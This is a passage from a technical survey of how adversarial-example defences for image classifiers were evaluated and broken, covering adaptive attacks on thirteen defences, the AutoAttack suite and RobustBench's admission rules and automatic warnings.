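Published results often contained signs that an attack was poorly adapted to the defence. Mixup Inference defends a network by blending each picture with random other pictures and averaging the network's answers. Its designers' adaptive attack did little better than one that ignored the blending, which suggested that it wasn't really adapted. The code showed that the attack was weak because it averaged several finished adversarial examples, each from an attack that had worked badly. Tramèr and colleagues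 instead averaged the gradient over the blended pictures at every step. This lowered accuracy from about 57% to 43.9%, close to the 42.5% of the same network without blending.

Another defence trained a group of networks to disagree about the wrong classes, and reported 48% accuracy at radius 0.01. Nothing in it seemed likely to mask gradients, but its designers had run PGD for only ten small steps. The adaptive attack did not need a new loss. Tripling the step size reduced accuracy to 26%, increasing the number of steps to 250 reduced it to 10%, and using three random starts per picture reduced it to 7%. A different kind of attack, which starts from a heavily altered picture and works back towards the original, reduced it to zero.

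ME-Net, which deletes pixels at random, reconstructs the picture from those that remain, and classifies the reconstruction, took more attempts to attack. Tramèr and colleagues first reproduced the designers' BPDA attack, which left 35% accuracy. They suspected that it took too little account of the random deletions, so they averaged each gradient over 40 draws, and accuracy fell to 15%. The BPDA stand-in assumes that the reconstruction resembles the original picture. They found that it often didn't, but a more careful stand-in worked slightly worse. Finally they attacked the classifier without the preprocessing and couldn't get its accuracy below 10% either. Training on damaged pictures had apparently made the network a little more robust, leaving little room for a better attack on the full defence to lower accuracy further.

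The adversarially trained version of ME-Net fell from 50% to 32% accuracy under attack, while ordinary adversarial training gives the same kind of network more than 40%. ME-Net was probably trained against too weak an attack, as with thermometer encoding in 2018. Adversarial training on its own still withstands adaptive attacks, according to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), though it scales poorly to large models and doesn't carry over from one threat model to another.

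### Keep the attack simple

Tramèr and colleagues stress above all that an attack should stay as close as possible to plain gradient steps on a suitable loss. When a simple attack fails, there are few possible faults to check. A complicated attack can fail for many reasons, such as two terms of its loss working against each other, and its designers may wrongly conclude that the defence is strong.

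One detector rejects a picture if random noise changes the prediction too much, or if a gradient attack needs too many steps to change the label. Clean pictures should pass both tests, and adversarial ones should fail at least one. The designers attacked the detector with a four-term loss, two terms of which needed BPDA. Tramèr and colleagues instead made an adversarial example that the classifier got wrong with high confidence, then searched the straight line between it and the original picture for a point that passed both tests. This attack reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0%, and the detector caught none of the adversarial examples.

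The advice to attack the whole defence seems to conflict with the advice to concentrate on the part that matters. The first applies mainly to preprocessing, which changes the classifier's input. One defence compressed each picture by keeping only its strongest frequency components, to resist an attacker who may change a few pixels by any amount. Its designers had tested it on adversarial examples made for an unprotected network. Tramèr and colleagues rewrote the compression in a differentiable form and attacked it together with the classifier. They needed to change a median of 14.8 pixels, compared with 15 for a network with no defence.

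The second piece of advice is for defences that combine many components. One or two of these often determine whether an attack succeeds, so an attacker can leave the others out of the loss, as long as the final image is still tested on the complete defence.

### A loss that measures success

A loss is consistent if raising it always makes the attack stronger, so that its optimum is a successful attack. An inconsistent loss is a separate problem from gradient masking, because the attack can fail even if the optimiser maximises the loss perfectly. Gradient masking may prevent the attacker from raising the loss even when it is the right one.

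Asymmetrical adversarial training, a defence that Tramèr and colleagues at first expected to survive, provides an example. One version has a separate detector for each class, and its answer is the class whose detector gives the highest score. The designers' attack maximised the highest score among the wrong classes. Suppose that the picture shows a frog and the attacker can reach either of two altered pictures:

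| | Frog | Truck | Ship | Label | Highest wrong score | Truck minus best other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5 | 2 | 1 | frog | 2 | −3 |
| Picture A | 9 | 6 | 5 | frog | 6 | −3 |
| Picture B | 3 | 4 | 1 | truck | 4 | +1 |

An optimiser using the designers' loss picks A, where every score has risen by four and the label is still "frog". The loss in the last column is positive exactly when the label is "truck", so an optimiser using it picks B. An attacker who will accept any wrong label can run this attack once for each wrong class and keep the best result. This is called a multi-targeted attack.

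The real defence also rejects pictures whose highest score is too low, so Tramèr and colleagues kept raising the target class's score after it had taken the lead. With the threshold set to reject 5% of clean pictures, accuracy fell from 55% to 37%. Doubling the number of steps and using ten random starts lowered accuracy by only about one more point. Because of this and the simplicity of the defence, they thought 37% was near the true figure, but it remains an upper bound.

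An attack can succeed without a consistent objective. EMPIR takes a majority vote of three networks that compute with different numerical precision. Tramèr and colleagues attacked the average of the three networks' probabilities because it was simple, though they knew this objective was inconsistent, since an attacker needs to fool only two of the three. The attack reduced accuracy to 1.5% at radius 0.031. EMPIR's designers had reported 13.5% accuracy at a radius three times as large.

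### Four defences and what broke them

**The Odds are Odd** is a detector built on the idea that noise affects adversarial examples more than clean pictures. Let z be the scores, y the predicted class, i another class and δ random noise. The detector computes how much the lead of y over i shrinks on average when noise is added:

[z_y(x) − z_i(x)] − E[z_y(x + δ) − z_i(x + δ)]

It rejects the picture if this drop is too large for any i. For example, a clean picture might have a lead of 8, which noise reduces to 7. PGD might push the lead of a wrong class up to 30, and noise might bring that down to 15, a suspicious drop. An attack that looks for the smallest change that flips the label stops with a lead of perhaps 0.5, and noise easily flips the label back. The designers had also combined PGD with EOT, which made the wrong label more stable under noise, but the initial lead was still abnormally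 high.

Tramèr and colleagues gave up maximising the error. They chose a clean picture x_t from another class and used PGD to copy its scores:

minimise ‖z(x′) − z(x_t)‖²

The adversarial frog then had the same scores as an ordinary truck. The designers had claimed to detect 71.4% of attacks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The new attack always fooled the classifier, and the detector caught 17% of the attempts, which the conference version of Tramèr and colleagues' paper counts as 17% accuracy. Averaging the new loss over the noise with EOT reduced accuracy to 0%. EOT had failed for the designers because they applied it to an unsuitable loss.

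**The generative classifier** scores each class by how well a model of that class accounts for the picture. For every class, it draws ten random codes, decodes them, and adds up four terms, including the error in reconstructing the input and the error in recovering the label. It also rejects pictures with unusual class probabilities. The designers attacked all these parts together, and accuracy on CIFAR-10 stayed above zero even at a radius of 25/255.

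Tramèr and colleagues compared the four terms and found that only the label error differed much between classes. PGD on that term alone, averaged over 100 codes, left less than 5% accuracy before rejection, and the detector caught about 10% of these attacks on CIFAR-10. Attacking the detector's statistic directly was slow and didn't work. Copying another class's internal values, as with The Odds are Odd, left 1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with the detector switched on. The CIFAR-10 version also allowed an easier attack, because it first passes the picture through an ordinary pretrained network and uses only the resulting features. If these match the features of a clean picture of a truck, everything computed from them matches too, including the detector's statistic, and attacking this way succeeded every time.

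**The Max-Mahalanobis loss** gives each class a fixed target point μ and trains the network to move its output g(x) towards the target of the correct class. The predicted label is the class with the nearest target. To run standard attacks, the designers used the negative distances to these targets as class scores. The best score was near 0 and the others were near −200, a gap that causes the same rounding problem as the multiplied scores.

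Dividing the scores by a constant helped only a little, taking accuracy from 24% to 18%. Tramèr and colleagues then dropped the cross-entropy loss and used the defence's own rule. For each wrong class t they moved the output towards that class's target:

minimise ‖g(x′) − μ_t‖²

Accuracy fell below 0.5% at radius 0.031. The designers' theory was elaborate, but the attack needed only the last step of the classification.

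**Error-correcting ensembles** give each class a codeword of zeros and ones and train one network per position to predict that digit. The label is the class whose codeword is closest to the combined output, so a few wrong digits shouldn't change it. The designers reported 57% accuracy at radius 0.031 and nearly 40% at radius 0.5. At radius 0.5 an attacker can make every picture grey, so no ten-class defence can beat 10%. The reported curve was therefore evidence of gradient masking, although the designers read its fall as evidence against it.

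The fault was in how the code calculated the loss. It squeezed each network's output into the range from 0 to 1, took a logarithm, turned the results into probabilities and took another logarithm. Tramèr and colleagues removed the squeezing and the first logarithm, and used a loss based on differences between scores. This reduced accuracy under attack to less than 20%. A multi-targeted attack with five random starts per target reduced it to about 5%.

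Following the 2019 guidelines would have exposed this last case, because they include the test at radius 0.5. Tramèr and colleagues found no such clear warning in The Odds are Odd, partly because it reported few figures.

### The claim that nobody can automate this

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", because no single strategy would have broken all thirteen defences. For example, running PGD for longer broke the group of disagreeing networks, but wouldn't have fixed the loss used against The Odds are Odd. Copying another class's scores worked on several detectors, but would probably fail on one built around an adversarially trained network, whose scores are hard to copy.

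They add what they call an informal no-free-lunch theorem: for any proposed attack, someone can build a weak defence that stops it. Attacks that broke earlier defences are therefore useful only as a preliminary check on a new one.

In their conclusion, they apply this to AutoAttack, Croce and Hein's suite. It had covered four of the thirteen defences, and it only partly broke two that the adaptive attacks broke completely. The accuracy of an adversarially trained network with k-Winners-Take-All, Xiao and colleagues' defence, fell to 0.16%. The suite also does not work directly on defences that reject inputs, as five of the thirteen do.

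A NeurIPS reviewer asked whether the failures could be distilled into automated strategies, and why black-box attacks that query the model wouldn't defeat all the defences. On the second point, ME-Net had withstood two such attacks, which perform poorly when a model can give different answers for the same image.

The no-free-lunch argument applies to any attack fixed in advance, including one written by hand. Human experts avoid this problem because they see the defence before they write the attack, and a program that could read the defence's code would have the same advantage. The thirteen cases are good evidence against using one fixed attack for every defence, but they don't show that people must continue to choose and adapt attacks by hand. In a later test, *AutoAdvExBench* (2025), an agent built on a language model broke 75% of defences written as exercises and 17% of those in researchers'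 original code.

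## AutoAttack, the fixed suite of 2020

Many designers can't attack their own defences as well as Tramèr and colleagues did. Croce and Hein responded to this problem with AutoAttack, a procedure meant to work on a new defence without adjustment. They had found that even papers that tried to follow the 2019 guidelines published misleading figures, and they blamed the lack of such a procedure. They did not claim that AutoAttack was the strongest attack possible.

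PGD's results can depend heavily on its step size. Croce and Hein tried steps of ε/10, ε/4 and 2ε, where ε is the radius of 8/255. On the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues, these left 46.49%, 46.30% and 48.13% accuracy. On a network trained with a variant called bilateral adversarial training, they left 54.84%, 49.01% and 35.15%. The largest step gave the weakest attack on the first network and by far the strongest on the second. A designer who had settled on ε/10, an ordinary choice, would have overstated the bilateral network's robustness by almost twenty percentage points.

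### Auto-PGD

Ordinary PGD keeps the same step size whether it has ten steps left or a thousand, and whether or not the loss is rising. Auto-PGD starts with very large steps and shrinks them when progress stalls. The user sets only the number of steps. One step is

z = P( x⁽ᵏ⁾ + η · sign(∇L) )

x⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ = P( x⁽ᵏ⁾ + 0.75 · (z − x⁽ᵏ⁾) + 0.25 · (x⁽ᵏ⁾ − x⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾) )

The top line is an ordinary PGD step of size η. The bottom line goes three quarters of the way to z and adds a quarter of the previous move, a momentum term that helps while the steps are large. At the start η is 2ε, or 16/255, the full width of the allowed box, so z can lie on the opposite side of the box from x.

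At certain checkpoints the attack decides whether to halve η. In a run of 100 steps, these come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. The long early intervals leave time to explore the whole region, and the short later ones allow finer adjustments. The attack halves η if either of these conditions holds:

1. The loss rose in fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint.
2. The attack didn't halve η at the last checkpoint, and the highest loss found so far hasn't improved since then.

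At step 22, for example, the attack halves η to 8/255 if the loss rose in 16 steps or fewer. Condition 2 catches an attack that repeats the same losses without improving. A loss that runs 1, 2, 3, 4, 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on satisfies the 75% rule because it rises in three steps out of four, but it never gets above 4. After each halving, the attack returns to the picture with the highest loss so far and searches around it with smaller steps.

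Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six versions of PGD (three step sizes, each with and without momentum) on 43 networks. With the cross-entropy loss, Auto-PGD did better than the best of the six on 32 networks. The average gain was small. Auto-PGD left an average accuracy of 54.00%, compared with 54.84% for the PGD version that most often came out best. On most of the networks where PGD did better, a step size of 2ε worked best, apparently because the defence masked its gradients. Steps that large amount to a random search partly guided by the gradient. Auto-PGD gives up this kind of search when it halves its step size, and on one bilateral network it left 67.77% accuracy where PGD with the largest step left 61.03%. Auto-PGD's main advantage is that it adjusts the step size itself, so users can't accidentally choose a bad one.

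### The Difference of Logits Ratio loss

A better step size doesn't help when large scores make the gradient round to zero, as in the earlier example of the multiplied scores. Suppose a network gives three classes the scores 5, 3 and 1, and the class with score 5 is correct. Its probability is

p = e⁵ / (e⁵ + e³ + e¹) ≈ 0.87

and the cross-entropy gradient is usable. Multiplying the scores by 100 lowers the runner-up's probability to about e⁻²⁰⁰, or 10⁻⁸⁷. The smallest positive number in 32-bit arithmetic is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the gradient becomes zero.

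Croce and Hein designed the Difference of Logits Ratio (DLR) loss to avoid this. "Logits" is another name for the raw scores. With z₍₁₎ as the highest score and z₍₃₎ as the third highest, the loss is

DLR = −(z_y − highest wrong score) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

For the scores 5, 3 and 1 this gives −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5. For 500, 300 and 100 it gives −200/400, which is again −0.5. The factor of 100 cancels in the gradient as well, so the attack takes the same steps on both networks. Adding a constant to every score also leaves the result unchanged, because the formula uses only differences between scores.

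DLR lies between −1 and 0 while the label is correct and is positive only when the label is wrong, so if an adversarial example exists, the loss reaches its maximum at one. The loss can also rise without bringing the attack closer to success. Lowering the third score in the example from 1 to −3 raises DLR from −0.5 to −0.25, although the correct class leads by as much as before. In practice this seems to do little harm. When Croce and Hein compared DLR with the plain difference between the highest wrong score and the correct one, the plain difference did up to 21 points worse on some networks and never more than 5 points better.

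AutoAttack uses a targeted version, which pushes the picture towards one chosen wrong class t:

−(z_y − z_t) / (z₍₁₎ − (z₍₃₎ + z₍₄₎)/2)

The denominator has to change because the old one would equal the numerator whenever t has the third-highest score, and the loss would then stay at −1 with no gradient to follow. The attack runs once for each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes on the original image. These are all the wrong classes on CIFAR-10, but only nine of 999 on ImageNet. Targeting can make a large difference. One defence, sensible adversarial learning, kept 48.41% accuracy against the untargeted attack with five random starts, but only 35.93% against the nine targeted runs.

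### FAB

PGD and Auto-PGD search within a radius fixed in advance. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (Croce and Hein, 2019) introduced FAB, which looks for the smallest change that flips the label, so a single run estimates robust accuracy at every radius. AutoAttack counts FAB as successful if the change it finds is within the chosen radius.

FAB treats the network as linear near the current picture. The correct class leads a wrong class t by z_y − z_t, and the decision boundary between them is where this lead reaches zero. If g is the gradient of the lead, the estimated l-infinity distance to the boundary is

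d = |z_y − z_t| / Σ|gᵢ|, summed over all input values i

Moving every value by d in the right direction changes the lead by d times the sum. If the lead is 2 and the sum is 100, d must be 2/100 to remove the lead, which is 0.02, or about 5/255. FAB moves straight to this estimated boundary, except where it has to keep colour values between 0 and 1, so it needs no step size. Multiplying the network's scores by 100 makes the fraction 200/10,000, which is still 0.02. Croce and Hein proved that such rescaling never changes the result of the attack.

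The network isn't linear, so FAB has to repeat the estimate from each new picture. Each move combines the boundary point nearest to the current picture with the one nearest to the original, so that FAB doesn't drift along the boundary, far from the original. The move also overshoots slightly to cross the boundary. Once the label flips, FAB moves a tenth of the way back towards the original and starts again from there, which tends to produce smaller and smaller changes. A short search along the line between the best adversarial example and the original then reduces the change further.

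The original version of FAB needs the gradients of all the classes at every step, which takes too much computation for ImageNet's thousand classes. AutoAttack uses a targeted version that works with one wrong class at a time.

### Square Attack

Square Attack uses random search instead of gradients (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, *Square Attack*). It makes a random change to the input, keeps the change if the correct class's lead shrinks, and discards it otherwise. The attacker needs only the network's score for each class.

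Most random changes to 3,072 values achieve little, so the attack has to choose its changes well. It first covers the picture with vertical stripes one pixel wide and shifts each colour in a stripe up or down by the full 8/255. It then picks squares at random positions. Within a square, it moves all the values of a colour to the same end of their allowed range. With AutoAttack's settings, the squares on a CIFAR-10 picture start 29 pixels wide and shrink to 4.

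Squares work well because most image classifiers process a picture with small square filters. For a given number of changed pixels, a square covers the largest number of complete filter positions. On one ImageNet network, Andriushchenko and colleagues needed an average of 73 queries with squares and 339 with the same number of changed pixels scattered at random.

Since every change uses the full limit, it doesn't matter whether the loss is flat close to the picture. In the earlier rounding example, Square Attack would move the pixel from 0.60 straight to 0.631 or 0.569, and 0.631 flips the label. Andriushchenko and colleagues found the same advantage against a real defence, an MNIST network trained with logit squeezing, which penalises large scores. PGD left the network with 70.6% accuracy from one random start and 5.0% from 10,000, while Square Attack left it with 2.6% in one run.

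### Running the four attacks in order

The standard settings are the same for every defence:

| Attack | What it uses | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy loss | gradients | 100 steps, one start |
| Auto-PGD, targeted DLR loss | gradients | 9 target classes, 100 steps each |
| FAB, targeted | gradients | 9 target classes, 100 steps each |
| Square Attack | scores only | 5,000 queries |

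AutoAttack first sets aside the pictures that the network gets wrong without any attack. It then runs the attacks in the order shown in the table, trying each one only on the pictures that earlier attacks failed to break. Skipping broken pictures saves time without affecting the final figure. A picture that survives every attack requires nearly 10,000 passes through the network, so robust networks take longer to test than weak ones.

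Most of that time may add nothing to the result. In *Less is More?* (July 2025), Melis, Scionis and colleagues ran the suite on 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures and recorded the result after each attack. On one adversarially trained network from RobustBench, Auto-PGD with cross-entropy had a success rate of 28.6% after 74 seconds. Adding the targeted attack raised this to 32.2% after 556 seconds. FAB and Square Attack took another half hour and did not fool the network on any more pictures. The results were almost the same on two other robust networks.

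On a fourth network, which relied on obfuscated gradients, FAB again added nothing, but Square Attack raised the success rate from 75.6% to 86.5%. Melis and colleagues conclude that these two attacks aren't worth the computation on models that don't obfuscate their gradients. But someone testing a new defence usually doesn't know whether it obfuscates gradients, and dropping Square Attack to save time would remove the part of the suite most likely to reveal that.

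### The results of 2020

Croce and Hein applied AutoAttack to more than 50 models from 35 papers, most of them from recent leading conferences. They found lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported in all but one or two cases (their abstract gives one exception and their introduction two). Accuracy was more than ten points lower for 13 of the 49 deterministic models, and more than thirty points lower for eight of those 13. The largest drop was for an MNIST defence, from a reported 64.25% to zero.

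The median drop was about four points. Some of the original papers used only part of the test set, so very small differences mean little. The sample is also incomplete, because several research teams didn't reply or couldn't supply their models.

The large drops changed the ranking of the defences. The two highest robust accuracies claimed for CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255 were 68.7% for adversarial interpolation training and 66.9% for a bilateral network. Under AutoAttack these models scored 36.45% and 26.93%, both below the 44.04% of the network by Mądry and colleagues that they were meant to improve on. The best model was now one that added extra training data to adversarial training, with 59.53% instead of the reported 62.5%.

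Four of the CIFAR-10 defences show why the suite needs different kinds of attack. The table gives the accuracy in per cent that each attack leaves on its own, followed by the combined result:

| Defence | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square Attack | Combined | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 | 47.04 |
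| Max-Mahalanobis loss | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 | 31.4 |
| Jacobian regularisation | 2.06 | 0.53 | 58.13 | 71.43 | 0.26 | 15.5 |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 | 52.4 |

On models trained with ordinary adversarial training, the three gradient attacks gave results within half a point of each other. On the other defences, three of the four attacks failed badly at least once. FAB failed on every picture that the k-Winners-Take-All network had classified correctly. The targeted DLR attack was the most dependable on the deterministic models, never more than 12 points behind the best single attack.

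Results on two of the models give some idea of how close AutoAttack came to the true robust accuracy. One was the only deterministic model whose reported accuracy AutoAttack failed to lower. Its designers had measured 52.81% using PGD with 180 random starts of 200 steps each, and AutoAttack reached 52.84% with far less computation. The other was an MNIST network trained to be provably robust, with a certified accuracy of 93.32%. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 93.96%, at most 0.64 points above the true figure. Both networks were trained with methods that don't depend on hiding gradients, so the results are weak evidence of how close AutoAttack gets on defences that do.

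### The masking it repairs and the masking it leaves

AutoAttack handles badly chosen step sizes and badly scaled scores without help from the user. The clearest case is the defence that uses the Max-Mahalanobis loss. Tramèr and colleagues had to write a special loss to break it, but the targeted DLR attack reduced its accuracy to 0.00% without anyone reading the defence's code.

The repair works only if the defence outputs its raw scores. If it converts them into probabilities first, the attack receives scores of 500, 300 and 100 as 1, 0 and 0. DLR is then −(1 − 0)/(1 − 0) = −1, and its gradient is zero because the conversion has already removed the information the loss needs. FAB has the same problem because it also relies on the defence's outputs.

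AutoAttack has no way to replace a step in the network that lacks a useful derivative. BPDA does this, but a person has to find the step and choose a substitute, so the suite includes nothing like it. Three of AutoAttack's attacks therefore follow whatever gradient the defence supplies, and only Square Attack needs no gradient. The k-Winners-Take-All network keeps only the largest values in each layer, so its output jumps whenever the set of largest values changes. Square Attack worked better on this network than the gradient attacks did, but a single run still missed many images that repeated runs later broke.

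AutoAttack also has no remedy for the vanishing gradients of defences that run a long optimisation for each image. It has a separate mode for randomised defences that averages gradients over several runs, but the user has to select it.

The 2018 list of warning signs included a black-box attack that beats the white-box ones. AutoAttack's separate results for each attack can reveal this sign, as they did for k-Winners-Take-All. The sign isn't conclusive, because Square Attack was also the strongest single attack on the provably robust MNIST network, whose accuracy under attack was less than a percentage point above its certified accuracy. Later versions of the code print warnings for several such conditions, but a person still has to decide what to do about them.

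## The three admission rules of RobustBench, 2020 to 2021

AutoAttack estimates robustness well for some kinds of defence and poorly for others, so anyone who builds a leaderboard on it must either accept some doubtful scores or exclude some defences. Croce and colleagues chose to exclude some. They had noticed that the same few features kept appearing in defences that stop standard attacks without being more robust, and they wrote the rules of RobustBench to keep out defences with those features.

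Earlier projects had no such rules. RobustML, a website, listed designers' claims next to attacks that other researchers sent in, but too few came in to keep the list current. A benchmark by Dong and colleagues accepted every kind of model. A few of these models had higher accuracy under the benchmark's attacks than under their designers' own, so the benchmark's upper bounds on their robust accuracy added no information to the published ones.

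### The rules and the reasons for them

RobustBench accepts a classifier only if it meets three conditions:

1. Its gradients with respect to the input are in general non-zero.
2. Its forward pass is fully deterministic.
3. Its forward pass contains no optimisation loop.

The forward pass is the whole computation from the picture to the class scores, including any step that cleans the picture first. Designers must also have a public paper and share the trained network with the maintainers, who run AutoAttack on it themselves. Until the designers share the network, the leaderboard can show their own AutoAttack result, marked as unverified.

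The gradient rule exists because three of AutoAttack's four attacks, FAB and the two versions of Auto-PGD, don't work when the gradient is zero. It excludes thermometer encoding and other defences that quantise the input. Square Attack would still run on them, but Croce and colleagues consider attacks without gradients weaker in general. BPDA, which approximates the missing gradients, is hard to standardise because each defence needs its own approximation. Excluding these defences also lost little, since Croce and colleagues knew of none that had achieved competitive robustness through zero gradients alone.

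The rule applies to the class scores, not to any particular loss. Croce and colleagues' leaderboard, published at a 2021 workshop, therefore includes the CIFAR-10 network whose cross-entropy gradient rounds to zero at nearly every input value.

The determinism rule keeps randomness from weakening any of the four attacks. The defences of 2018 showed that random choices misdirect the gradient attacks. Square Attack compares scores before and after each change, so noise can make a useless change look helpful. FAB stops close to the decision boundary, where a slight variation in the network can undo the adversarial change, so Croce and Hein left it out of their tests of randomised defences. Averaging over many runs often helps but isn't always enough. Robust accuracy is also defined differently for randomised classifiers, so a score of 50% doesn't necessarily mean the same for a randomised classifier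 as for a deterministic one.

Random resizing and ME-Net both break the determinism rule. Croce and colleagues acknowledge that randomness can make a classifier more robust and even lead to certificates, which are proofs that small changes to a picture can't alter the result. Randomised smoothing, for example, allows such a proof by having a network classify many noisy copies of a picture and choosing the most common label. In the project's GitHub introduction, Croce and colleagues exempt methods with such proofs from their general criticism of defences that break the rules, but the determinism rule itself contains no exemption.

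The loop rule is also there because of the gradient attacks, since backpropagating through an optimisation loop is very difficult or takes an extreme amount of computation. Defense-GAN, for example, uses a loop to search for the picture closest to the input that its generator can produce. Square Attack doesn't need the gradient, but every query has to run the whole loop, so 5,000 queries with a 200-step loop would take a million steps per picture. Croce and colleagues note that testing such a defence usually requires losses written by hand, such as one that combines the loop's objective with the classification loss.

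### Applying the rules to common designs

| Design | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | admitted | it changes only how the network learns its weights |
| Deterministic ensemble with averaged scores | admitted | the average has ordinary gradients |
| Input quantisation | excluded | zero gradients |
| Random resizing | excluded | random forward pass |
| Generative purification, such as Defense-GAN | excluded | optimisation loop, often with random starts |
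| Equilibrium or ODE layers | borderline | they iterate on each input without necessarily optimising anything |

A neural ODE layer defines its output as the solution of a differential equation, and a numerical solver computes it in many small steps. An equilibrium layer repeats an operation until the result stops changing. Both can cause the same trouble for backpropagation as an optimisation loop, but the loop rule doesn't clearly cover them. RobustBench accepted one such model, a large network with a neural ODE block by Kang and colleagues. In early 2022 it was sixth in the project's list of CIFAR-10 models, with 93.73% clean accuracy and 64.20% robust accuracy.

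Small differences in design can decide whether a defence is admitted. The list includes an ensemble of three ResNet-50 networks, with 51.56% robust accuracy. An ensemble that outputs only the number of votes for each class would break the gradient rule, because a count doesn't change when the input changes slightly. Purification by a single deterministic pass through a network would obey all three rules. The rules cover only classifiers that output a score for every class and nothing else, which leaves out detectors that can reject an image.

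None of the rules requires a defence to do well. The workshop leaderboard included several published defences with less than 1% accuracy under AutoAttack.

### k-Winners-Take-All

A defence can obey all three rules even if its designers meant to deprive attackers of useful gradients. Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019), in *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, proposed a network "whose adversarial examples are evasive rather than eliminated". They replaced the ReLU units with a function that keeps the k largest values in a layer and sets the others to zero:

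φ(y)ⱼ = yⱼ if yⱼ is one of the k largest values in y, and 0 otherwise

The designer chooses the fraction γ of values to keep. With γ = 0.1, a layer of 1,000 values keeps 100.

Suppose a layer has the values 5, 3.01, 3.00 and 1, and k is 2, so the function keeps only 5 and 3.01. A unit in the next layer multiplies the four values by 1, 2, −2 and 0 and adds the results, which gives 5 + 6.02 = 11.02. A tiny change to the picture then turns 3.01 into 3.00 and 3.00 into 3.02. The function now keeps the third value instead of the second, and the unit's output drops to 5 − 6.04 = −1.04. In a ReLU network, all four values would pass through, and the output would drop only from 5.02 to 4.96.

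As long as the winners in every layer stay the same, the network is a linear function with an ordinary gradient. The gradient is undefined only where the winners change, so the network has "in general non-zero gradients", as RobustBench requires. But those places lie very close together. Xiao and colleagues proved this for a layer with random weights. Let m be the number of input values and β the square of the change's size relative to the input, leaving out any part that merely scales the whole input. If the layer's width is at least of the order of

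(m/γβ) · log(m/γβ)

then a change of that size or more almost certainly alters the set of winners. A change half as large needs a layer about four times as wide, so in a wide layer even small changes are enough.

Training still works because changing the weights alters the set of winners for only a few training pictures, and averaging the loss largely smooths out the resulting jumps.

Xiao and colleagues knew that BPDA had broken earlier defences with shattered gradients, but argued that it wouldn't work here. They knew of no smooth approximation to their function and, even if one existed, its errors would build up from layer to layer. In their own tests on CIFAR-10 at radius 0.031, an adversarially trained ResNet-18 had 43.6% accuracy with ReLU and 50.7% with their function. They also checked for one of the warning signs from 2018, black-box attacks doing better than white-box ones. Transfer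 attacks left accuracy at 73.4%, so they concluded that the sign was absent.

Tramèr and colleagues thought this check was too weak. Even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time, and Xiao and colleagues hadn't tried black-box attacks that query the defended network itself. They ran their attacks for only 20 to 40 steps, without restarts, and two of the attacks minimised the l2 norm of the change, although their claim was about the l-infinity norm.

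Tramèr and colleagues first ran PGD for 400 steps. The loss fluctuated wildly with no steady trend, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples by chance. They then plotted the correct class's lead along a random direction, changing each input value by at most 0.1% of the range. The lead stayed roughly constant, jumped, and stayed roughly constant again. The gradient was correct on each of these short flat stretches but didn't show what happened beyond the next jump.

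They therefore estimated a gradient over a much wider area. At each step they added random noise with a standard deviation of 8/255 to the picture and measured the loss, then subtracted the same noise from the picture and measured it again. They used 20,000 noisy pictures per step and took the average trend as the direction for PGD. After 100 steps per picture, accuracy had fallen from the claimed 50.0% to 0.16%. This answers the argument about BPDA, because the attack smooths the loss of the whole network and needs no stand-in for any layer. The new function had also undone most of the benefit of adversarial training, since the same network with ReLU kept more than 40% accuracy under the designers' attacks.

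AutoAttack doesn't contain an attack like this. Its white-box attacks together reduced the accuracy of a k-Winners-Take-All network to about 30%, so the final score of 18.50% and the later 7.40% both depended on Square Attack. Croce and Hein had earlier tested Square Attack with ten starts and twice the usual number of queries, which reduced accuracy to 8.0% on 500 images.

Both groups attacked the defence of Xiao and colleagues at practically the same radius, but on different networks:

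| Network | Attack | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | designers' attacks | 52.4% |
| DenseNet-121 | AutoAttack | 18.50% |
| DenseNet-121 | Square Attack with 30 starts | 7.40% |
| ResNet-18, adversarially trained | designers' attacks | 50.0% |
| ResNet-18, adversarially trained | PGD with smoothed gradients | 0.16% |

The difference between 7.40% and 0.16% may therefore come partly from the networks. It may also come from the amount of computation, since Square Attack makes 5,000 queries per run, or 150,000 in 30 runs, while the smoothed gradients took two million evaluations of the loss per picture. A reader could not have learned from the three rules that AutoAttack's score was far too high.

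### The automatic warnings

Croce and colleagues responded to this case by adding a warning to AutoAttack that appears if Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points after the white-box attacks have finished. On the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, that means Square Attack broke more than 20 images that the gradient attacks could not. The drop was more than ten percentage points for the k-Winners-Take-All network, the only model on the leaderboard in 2021 that triggered the warning.

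Other warnings appear when a defence seems to break the rules. These automatic checks date from September 2021, according to a copy of the project's release notes on Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source software.

| What triggers the warning | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| The outputs for the same picture vary between runs | a randomised defence |
| Some pictures have zero gradients | a step without a usable derivative |
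| The classifier computes gradients during inference | an optimisation loop |
| Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points | gradient masking of some kind |

The checks detect symptoms, so they can miss a defence that causes the same problem in another way. The zero-gradient warning isn't triggered by gradients that are non-zero but misleading, like those of k-Winners-Take-All. The warning for optimisation loops isn't triggered by a long loop that never computes a gradient, such as the solver in a neural ODE layer.

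The warning based on Square Attack works only if that attack succeeds where the others fail. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) describes fully differentiable networks that mask their gradients. Square Attack is partly effective against these networks, but a simple randomised ensemble of several of them easily defeats it. Such an ensemble breaks the determinism rule, so it would be excluded even though the warning would miss it.

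### Attacks from outside

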